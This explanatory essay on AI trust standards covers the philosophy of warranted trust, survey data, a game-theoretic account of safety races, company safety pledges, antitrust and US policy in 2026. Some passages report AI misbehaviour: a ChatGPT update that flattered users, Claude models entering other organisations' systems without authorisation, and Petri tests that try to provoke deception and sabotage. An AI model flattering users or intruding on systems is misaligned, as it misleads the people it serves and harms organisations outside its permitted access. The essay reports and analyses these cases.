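# Trust standards for AI products: what a high bar would require and how it could be verified

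## What it means to trust an AI product

A trust standard for AI products is a public requirement that a product must meet before its maker asks people to rely on it. These products are mostly chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language and increasingly act for their users, sending messages or spending money. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026). Few of those users could test a chatbot properly, so they go by the company's name, what friends say, or the fact that it has worked so far.

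To trust a product is to rely on it without being able to check everything it does. Many philosophers think trust requires more than reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that it also requires a commitment from the trusted party. Someone may count on a colleague who always brings too much lunch, but has no right to feel betrayed if the colleague brings none one day, unless the colleague had in some way promised to bring it. Software can't make such a commitment, but the company that sells it can, and a published standard is one way to get that commitment in writing.

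### The example assistant

One hypothetical AI product is a phone app that answers health questions and can book and pay for medical appointments. People already ask general chatbots health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 25% ever use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

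A woman who opens the example assistant at eleven at night with a tight feeling in her chest relies on it for at least five things:

- Safety. If this could be a heart attack, the assistant must send her to emergency care and not offer her an appointment on Thursday.
- Reliability. The same symptoms in different words should get the same advice, and a booking should go through every time.
- Privacy. Her symptoms, and any test results she uploads, should go nowhere she has not agreed to.
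- Honesty. The assistant should admit when it does not know, report truthfully whether it made the booking, and not pass off a clinic that pays for referrals as the best one for her.
- Staying within instructions. It should book what she asked for and spend no more than she allowed.

A product can pass on any one of these and fail on another. An assistant that gives the same wrong advice about chest pain every time is reliable but unsafe. Another might give excellent advice while its maker sells the transcripts. Users seem to make some of these distinctions themselves. Of the people in the Pew survey who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, but only 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

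She is also relying on the whole product, which includes the model (the trained network that produces the text) together with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and users. Suppose the company behind the example assistant licenses its model from a large AI developer, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to booking and payment software, adds a filter that looks for signs of an emergency, and designs the screens. Any of those additions can make the product worse than its model. An out-of-date list of clinics will send people to clinics that have closed, and an instruction to favour partner clinics will make the app's recommendations dishonest even if the model is otherwise honest. Additions can also make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, a working spending cap in the payment software limits what the app can spend, whatever the model does.

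Users belong on the list because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on what people do with it. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a survey of 1,343 US adults by the health policy organisation KFF, found that 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional. A slightly wrong answer matters less when a doctor sees the patient the next day. The woman with the tight chest therefore needs evidence about the whole app, and good test results for the model cover only one component of it.

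### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill said, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." She called simply building more trust "a stupid aim", though companies and governments often talk about AI as if more trust were plainly better. People give trust, and before they do, they have to judge trustworthiness, which for an AI product means the properties of the product and its maker that would justify relying on it. O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability at a particular task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

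People can trust someone who is untrustworthy or distrust something that deserves trust. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each. Investors, including professionals, entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles, and so exposed their own and other people's children to the disease.

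Suppose the example assistant has a million users and glowing reviews. It is quick, friendly, and right about colds and rashes, but it misses heart attacks that begin with nausea and an aching back. Very few users will run into this fault, and those who do may die or be too ill to write a review. The assistant's popularity reflects what users can notice, which is mostly speed, tone and convenience. O'Neill rejects the advertiser's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

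A small firm might make a rival app whose advice is as good as a careful doctor's, test it thoroughly in private, and announce that it is safe. But the maker of the popular app has announced the same thing, and nobody outside the two companies can tell which announcement to believe. The rival app deserves trust, but a sensible person still has no good reason to trust it. This problem is harder than distrust of the MMR vaccine, because a patient doctor might have persuaded parents who refused MMR by showing them the evidence they were ignoring, but would have no such evidence to show people about the rival app.

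Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if the evidence did. An attempt to make this precise for AI comes from Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg. On their account people always trust a model to keep some "contract", a stated or unstated expectation about what it will do, and the model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted only if the trustworthiness is what causes it. That suggests an experiment:

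1. Measure how far people trust the system.
2. Change how well the system really performs, for instance by handicapping it or by improving its predictions.
3. Measure their trust again.

How much trust changes when a model gets better or worse indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Jacovi and Miller give trust in an attractive interface as an example of trust that would not change. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so someone who judges by the interface will often be right. But if the model got worse behind the same interface, that person's confidence would stay the same. Jacovi and Miller also cite earlier work in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

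A person's trust in a good product can still be unwarranted if it is based on the wrong thing. This does no harm until the company switches to a cheaper model, and then the user has no warning.

Suppose the example assistant's emergency advice became 10% worse overnight. Hardly any user's trust would change, because no single user sees enough emergencies to notice. An ordinary person's trust in this product can therefore be warranted only by evidence that covers enough cases, such as a large test or a record of incidents, and only if bad results reach the user. Jacovi and Miller call this extrinsic trust, and say that it amounts to trust in the evaluation scheme. Trust is intrinsic when the user follows the system's reasoning and finds that it matches what good reasoning on the subject should look like. A cardiologist might be able to do this with advice about chest pain, but a layperson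 doesn't know what good reasoning about it should look like, so a clear explanation from the app does not help much.

### What surveys of trust measure

The largest recent survey is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a joint study with the University of Melbourne. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). When asked "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?", 46% said they were at least somewhat willing. The figure was 52% for AI in healthcare, the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries. More respondents had faith in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethical soundness (52%).

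Such figures depend a good deal on the question. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025 and found that a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among recent users, about a third trusted its accuracy "strongly" or "somewhat", 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Only 4% trusted it strongly. In the KFF survey a few months later, 69% of users trusted the answers they got about physical health, against about 18% of people who had never used AI that way, according to Digital Health Insights. American opinion probably did not change that much in a few months. Gallup's neutral option, which a third of recent users chose, may account for much of the gap. O'Neill makes a related complaint about polls on trust in general. People asked whether they trust fishmongers, for example,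 would sensibly ask "To do what?" before answering.

People's actions may show how much they trust AI better than what they tell a pollster about their trust. Gallup estimates from its survey that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. If trust means relying on something one cannot check, many of them trusted the AI's answer a great deal, however they would have rated their trust in a survey.

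A poll cannot show whether AI products deserve the trust they get. If KPMG's 46% rose to 60% next year, the rise could be good or bad news depending on whether the products were sound, which the survey does not measure.

### Who decides now, and the four parts of a standard

The developer usually decides whether an AI product is good enough to release. For a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, the company tests what the model can do and how it might cause harm, adds safeguards, and sometimes gives outside testers access for a period. It writes up the results in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with the model. Its own managers then judge whether the results are good enough. The outside testers may not be very independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's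 Future*, written in September 2026 by a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, notes that AI companies have in many cases paid their reviewers and hired away the reviewers' staff with better offers.

The judgements may still be right. But O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide their untrustworthiness, so an untrustworthy company's report will read much like an honest company's. This also hurts the honest company, which has no good way to set itself apart.

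A trust standard takes the judgement of a product away from its developer, and it needs four parts to do so. The threshold is the level of risk or performance that separates passing from failing. The evidence is whatever the standard accepts as showing whether a product meets the threshold. The checker examines that evidence, and the consequence is what happens if the product fails.

One clause of a standard for the example assistant might require the app to advise emergency care in at least 999 of every 1,000 test conversations that describe a possible heart attack. The number is only illustrative. Emergency doctors would write the conversations, and a testing body that the company can neither choose nor dismiss would run them on the version of the app that customers use. The company must never have seen the conversations. If the app falls short, the company would have to switch off its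 symptom advice until the app passes.

A standard without a threshold is roughly a system card, which reports results and lets each reader decide what to make of them. If the standard does not specify what counts as evidence, the company can pick the tests on which its product does well. The public has to take the company's word for the results unless someone outside the company checks them. There must also be a consequence for failing, or a product that fails will stay on sale.

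Even a complete standard would not remove the need for trust. In the 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted on the site of Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, O'Neill argued that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. If a testing body checks the app, the woman with the tight chest trusts that body more and the app's maker less, which is an improvement only if the testing body is easier to judge than the maker.

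Who can use the evidence also matters. O'Neill argues that systems of accountability give institutions a reason to behave well, by finding and punishing bad conduct, and also help people without expertise decide whom to trust. Evidence that serves the first purpose may be useless for the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding it and which mainly protects the doctor from liability. Similarly, a hundred-page system card could be valuable to a regulator but no help to someone deciding whether to believe an app. Reducing the card to a grade creates a different problem. O'Neill points out that school league tables are easy to read because they treat a good mark in any subject as equal to a good mark in any other, which hardly anyone believes.

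## How a common standard differs from competition over safety claims

Without a standard, AI companies compete on what they say about safety, and buyers can't tell which claims to believe. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is a bad used car) describes how such markets tend to get worse. The seller knows whether a car is bad and the buyer doesn't, so the buyer will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and the price drops again.

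The same thing could happen with health apps. Suppose a well-tested app costs its maker $12 a month per user and a poorly tested one costs $6. A buyer who could tell them apart would pay $15 for the well-tested app and $7 for the other. But buyers can't tell them apart, and if half the apps on sale are well tested, they will pay at most $11, the average of the two. The maker of the well-tested app then loses a dollar a month on every user, and either leaves the market or, more likely, cuts the testing. Once every app is poorly tested, the price falls to $7, and nobody can buy a well-tested app for $12, though people would have paid $15 for it.

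Announcing that the app is safe does not help the careful maker, because the careless maker can make the same claim for free. Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licences could keep good sellers in a market. A guarantee works because it costs the seller of bad cars more to honour, but refunding a month's subscription does little for someone whose heart attack the app missed. A brand name works if customers later find out whether the product was good, and most users of a health app never will.

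### A game with two companies

Companies face the same pressure when they decide how much to test. Suppose two companies are about to release competing products, and each can either test properly, which takes time and money, or skip the tests and ship early. The first number in each cell is what the company earns, and the second is what its rival earns, in any unit.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
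|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival tests, the company earns 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If the rival skips, the company earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. The company earns 1 more by skipping whatever the rival does, so skipping is its dominant strategy. The same is true for the rival, so both skip and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. This prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety effort because its rivals might lower theirs.

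Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

A standard changes the payoffs by adding a penalty. Suppose a company that skips its tests has to pay a fine *F* if the checker catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Skipping then earns an average of 4 − *pF* against a rival that tests and 2 − *pF* against one that skips, while testing still earns 3 and 1. Testing is the better choice in both cases when *pF* is greater than 1. With a fine of 5, *p* has to be more than 20%. If the checker catches only 10% of offenders, the expected penalty is 0.5, and skipping still earns more even with the standard.

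A larger fine can make up for weak checking. If the fine is 20 times what a company gains from a violation, a detection rate of only 5% is enough. But real fines have ceilings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's law on frontier AI sets a maximum of $1 million each time a company violates its own published safety framework. If a violation lets a company ship a month early, and that month is worth $10 million, the fine would not deter it even if the regulator caught every violation.

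The checker may also wrongly fine a company that did test. If this happens with probability *q*, testing is the better choice only when (*p* − *q*)*F* is greater than 1. With a fine of 5, a checker that catches 30% of the companies that skip testing and wrongly fines 15% of those that test gives a value of 0.75, so skipping is again the better choice. When *p* and *q* are equal, no fine is large enough. The strength of a standard is therefore limited by how well the checker can tell a company that did the work from one that didn't.

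In reality, companies release products repeatedly, which can help keep them testing. Each might test for as long as the other does and stop for good if the other ever skips. Skipping would then gain a company 1 today and lose it 1 in every later round, so it would keep testing as long as it valued the next round at least half as much as the present one. This arrangement also depends on verification, because each company must be able to see whether the other skipped.

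### Can safety be a selling point?

Optimists reply that customers can do the punishing. If people prefer safe products, a company that invests in safety will win business, and its rivals will have to follow. Anthropic has popularised the term "race to the top" for this. In the game, a company that skips its tests loses business, and if the expected loss is more than 1, no regulator is needed.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that this is roughly what has happened. He says the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. His main example is Petri, an AI system that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to provoke deception,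 flattery, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the conversations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such tools that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Misbehaviour, as measured by Petri, fell sharply over 2025 while the models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved.

Rinehart also makes a more general argument, from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Nobody knows in advance which measures will make a technology safer, so society has to search for them by building, probing and correcting things. Each correction makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous also means giving up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. Rinehart grants that nothing guarantees the trend will continue in much more capable models.

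The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that competition over safety claims works. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", though xAI faced the same competitors and wanted the same customers. Petri also tests models from different companies in the same way and produces comparable scores, so part of the improvement Rinehart credits to competition may be due to something that already resembles a common standard.

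Customers are good at noticing only certain faults. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People complained at once, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised fixes and the company withdrew the update. Competition worked in this case because the fault was obvious to everyone who used the product.

The example assistant has faults of both kinds. If a bug ruins one user's booking in fifty, it will annoy 20,000 of a million users, and the company will hear about it quickly. Suppose that 500 of the million ask the app about a heart attack in a given year. An app that misses 1% of heart attacks will fail 5 people, and an app that misses 5% will fail 25. The second app is five times as dangerous, but the difference is only 20 people in a million, so a user who asks her friends which app is better will almost certainly not hear of any of them. Even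 if customers who discovered such a fault would take away business worth 5, a 4% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty 0.2, far below the 1 needed to make testing worthwhile.

Delay has a similar effect, because a leak of health records may come to light years after the company saved money through poor security. Some harm also falls on people who were never customers, such as the victims of a fraudster who used a chatbot to write convincing letters, and the fraudster has no reason to switch to a safer product.

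Even where competition pushes companies towards safer practices, it doesn't push all of them or do so quickly. Meta published its first safety framework, a policy on how it would handle catastrophic risks from its models, 17 months after Anthropic published one. Competition can improve the best company's practices without changing the worst company's, and the woman with the tight chest may be using the worst company's app.

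### What happened to the companies' promises

Seven outside experts graded nine leading AI companies for the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth so far. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. It used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts graded each company on an absolute scale, not against its rivals, and the institute averaged their grades.

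| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (4.0 = A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

These grades should be read with some care because the institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The grades can therefore fail to distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release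 their models openly, because their customers add safeguards of their own. This objection has some merit for a bare model but less for a chatbot that Mistral runs itself.

The grades also distinguish being safer than rivals from being safe enough. Anthropic came first but got a C+. In a competition over safety claims, a company can truthfully advertise itself as safer than its rivals even when none of the companies is safe enough. One reviewer complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as the safer choice although the differences between them are marginal for the largest risks.

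The changes to the companies' pledges matter more here than the ranking because they are easier to check in published documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, whatever other companies did. By the summer of 2026, all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Such a pledge looks like part of a standard because it has a threshold and a consequence, but the company that made it can withdraw it.

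Stelling and colleagues, who work with the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and wrote that they "may consider" a pause rather than that they "will" pause. Seven of the twelve got zero for involving internal auditors.

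These scores rate companies' documents, and a company might do more or less than it has written down. Some of the frameworks have also changed since they were scored. The low scores aren't fully separate confirmation of the Index, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of those practices would score 54%, three times the median. A common standard could therefore demand a good deal more than most companies now promise while asking only for practices that at least one company has already accepted.

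### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors do. OpenAI's, for example, allows it to adjust requirements in response to what rivals release. A reviewer for the Index saw the same pattern across the developers: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now intends to keep pace with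 competitors even when a release would be unsafe, and that it binds itself only when it is in the lead.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. In the release game, a company that tests while its rival skips earns 1 instead of 2, and the less careful company wins the market. A company that pauses alone might well do the public no good. But every company can use the same argument. If each will relax its standards once it believes the others have, and none can see what the others are doing, a rumour is enough to start the race.

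Conditional promises can also sustain a good arrangement. In the repeated version of the game, each company keeps testing as long as the other does. For this to work, the companies must agree on what counts as testing and be able to tell who has stopped. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if companies in several countries did so together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute observes that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

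On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit itself. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible among the signatories. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, so a reputation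 for safety could be worth a great deal to the company.

The published record supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges, and the company's best defence is its argument about pausing alone. The conclusion that it is "not a safe AI company" is harder to assess. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the Index's reviewers, both signed the statement a few months after the Index ranked Anthropic above every other company. These positions can be consistent, since the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. But the signatories don't say what level of risk a safe AI company would have to stay below, and neither does Anthropic when it presents itself as one. Without an agreed bar, the signatories' conclusion is as hard to test as Anthropic's claim, even with a thousand signatures behind it.

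Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks Anthropic's safety policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism matters more for the example assistant. When companies decide for themselves what "safe" covers, a framework can have strict rules about biological weapons but none about answering questions on chest pain.

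### Why rivals can't simply agree on a bar

Both companies in the release game would be better off if they agreed to test, but competition law makes such an agreement difficult. The same table describes a price-fixing cartel if "test" becomes "keep the price high" and "skip" becomes "undercut". Both sellers earn 3 while the cartel holds, either can earn 4 by cheating, and both earn 2 when they compete. Antitrust law exists largely to keep companies competing, because customers gain when they do. The table doesn't include customers' payoffs, so it can't show whether an agreement would protect customers or harm them.

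US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A good motive may not make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society said that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, an argument close to the one about a race to the bottom in AI, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger.

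AI companies ran into this problem on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting, but the company also asked Congress whether a joint slowdown might break antitrust law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026).

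Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They object to a private deal between the companies, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. The court must decide whether four public statements amount to a deal.

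Fear of antitrust lawsuits may do more damage than the lawsuits themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear can deter companies from testing models together and sharing information, even when doing so would clearly be beneficial. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may keep companies from testing each other's models before release, when testing could still prevent harm.

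Antitrust law may leave companies more room to cooperate on safety than they think. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes to collective safety work. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view. They opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert suggested leaving the work to a standard-setting organisation. Another noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that keep competitors out. A third thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and that the government should write the rules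 in advance.

Officials are suspicious too. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies off the antitrust laws. The Trump administration described their request for an exemption as digging a moat, a barrier against new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a standard that cost $50 million to pass, whatever the size of the product, would benefit the four largest companies by driving out smaller competitors, such as a small firm with an excellent health app.

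All this is a much stronger argument against letting the companies set the standard among themselves than against having a standard. An agreement to slow down restricts what customers can buy, but a requirement that every health app pass the same heart-attack test leaves the makers free to compete on price, speed and everything else. If a government imposes the requirement, the companies don't need to agree on anything.

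### Five questions for any proposed standard

Companies, campaigners and governments all use the word "standard" loosely. Five questions help to tell a real one from another round of claims:

1. Does every competing product face the same bar? If each company writes its own, a pass means something different each time.
2. Did someone fix the bar before the results came in? A company that sees its results first can draw the line just below them.
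3. Do outsiders check? They need enough access to tell a company that tested from one that skipped.
4. Does the public learn about failures? If only passes appear, a product that never took the test looks the same as one that failed it.
5. Does failing cost more than cutting corners saves? The cost has to be multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| | Typical company framework | *AI Safety Index* | Heart-attack clause for the example assistant |
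|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for all | No | Yes | Only if it covers every health app |
| Fixed beforehand | Yes, but the company can revise it | Partly, since reviewers choose their own weights | Yes |
| Outsiders check | Rarely | They grade, mostly from the companies' own documents | Yes |
| Failures published | At the company's discretion | Yes | Not yet |
| Failure costly | The company decides | To its reputation only | Yes, the app loses its symptom advice |

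A strength of the heart-attack clause, which requires 999 right answers in 1,000, is that an outside body runs the test. But the clause would have to cover every app that gives advice about symptoms, or careful makers would take on a burden that their rivals avoid. The testing body would also have to publish the failures, so that users could learn that an app had missed 30 heart attacks in 1,000 before they relied on it.

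## What companies must show before release today

As of December 2026, a company can sell a new frontier model in the United States without anyone's permission. It may have to publish documents about the model and may have promised to hire an auditor. The European Union asks for more, but has postponed its strictest rules for AI products.

These rules impose three different duties, which are easy to confuse because all of them involve tests and reports. The heart-attack clause for the example assistant can show the difference:

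- A duty to publish. The company must release a document on how it tests the app and what it found. If the document reports that the app missed 30 heart attacks in 1,000, the company can still sell it.
- A duty to test. The company must run the test, perhaps by a set method, and perhaps send the results to a regulator. It can sell the app whatever the score.
- A duty to pass. The company can't sell the app until it gets at least 999 of the 1,000 conversations right.

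Only a requirement to pass a test before release keeps a bad product off the market. That requirement can still be weak if the company sets the passing score or grades the test itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. The text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls:

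1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
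4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's words about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents during testing.

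Under the accord, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs its monitoring to catch half of its model's attempts to break into other systems, and it does catch half, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The accord sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't let the auditor delay a release. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems, but the company can do so after the model is on sale.

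The accord also promises that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires sharing them with the government or the public. Users would know that an audit had taken place but not what the auditor found, which is weak evidence that trust is warranted. The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor.

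The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, the companies would need to see one another's tests, but the accord commits them only to regular meetings on standards and best practices.

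The accord has one advantage over the companies' separate promises. Six competitors accepted the same four layers on the same day, so a company that pays for an auditor knows that its main American rivals have promised to pay for one too. The signatories also accepted that turning the commitments into law may make sense later.

At first the commitments had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

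| By the end of | Each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | set up its safety team, engaged an outside auditor and said how and when it will build its technical controls |
| January 2027 | adopted basic standards for those controls and, if possible, convened the board committee to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The auditors have no set date to finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor reported anything. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before they are required to have any minimum standards to audit.

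### The government's own tests

The federal government has a separate, voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. It comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Trump had refused to sign a stronger draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

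The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, that process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

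Unlike the threshold in a trust standard, this one only identifies models that the government would like to examine, and a developer whose model crosses it can still release the model. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Companies may still find the tests hard to ignore. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

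Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, Semafor reported, and briefed the leading companies a few days later. The administration does not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its main terms, based on other reports and people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review. Companies should submit a model as close as possible to the version they will launch, so that the results are more relevant to the product people will use. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the company's own staff may have only limited access to it.

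The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Both supporters and opponents of stronger AI regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers would come to prefer models that looked "government-approved". A small company that missed the briefing also has to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to volunteer for a review.

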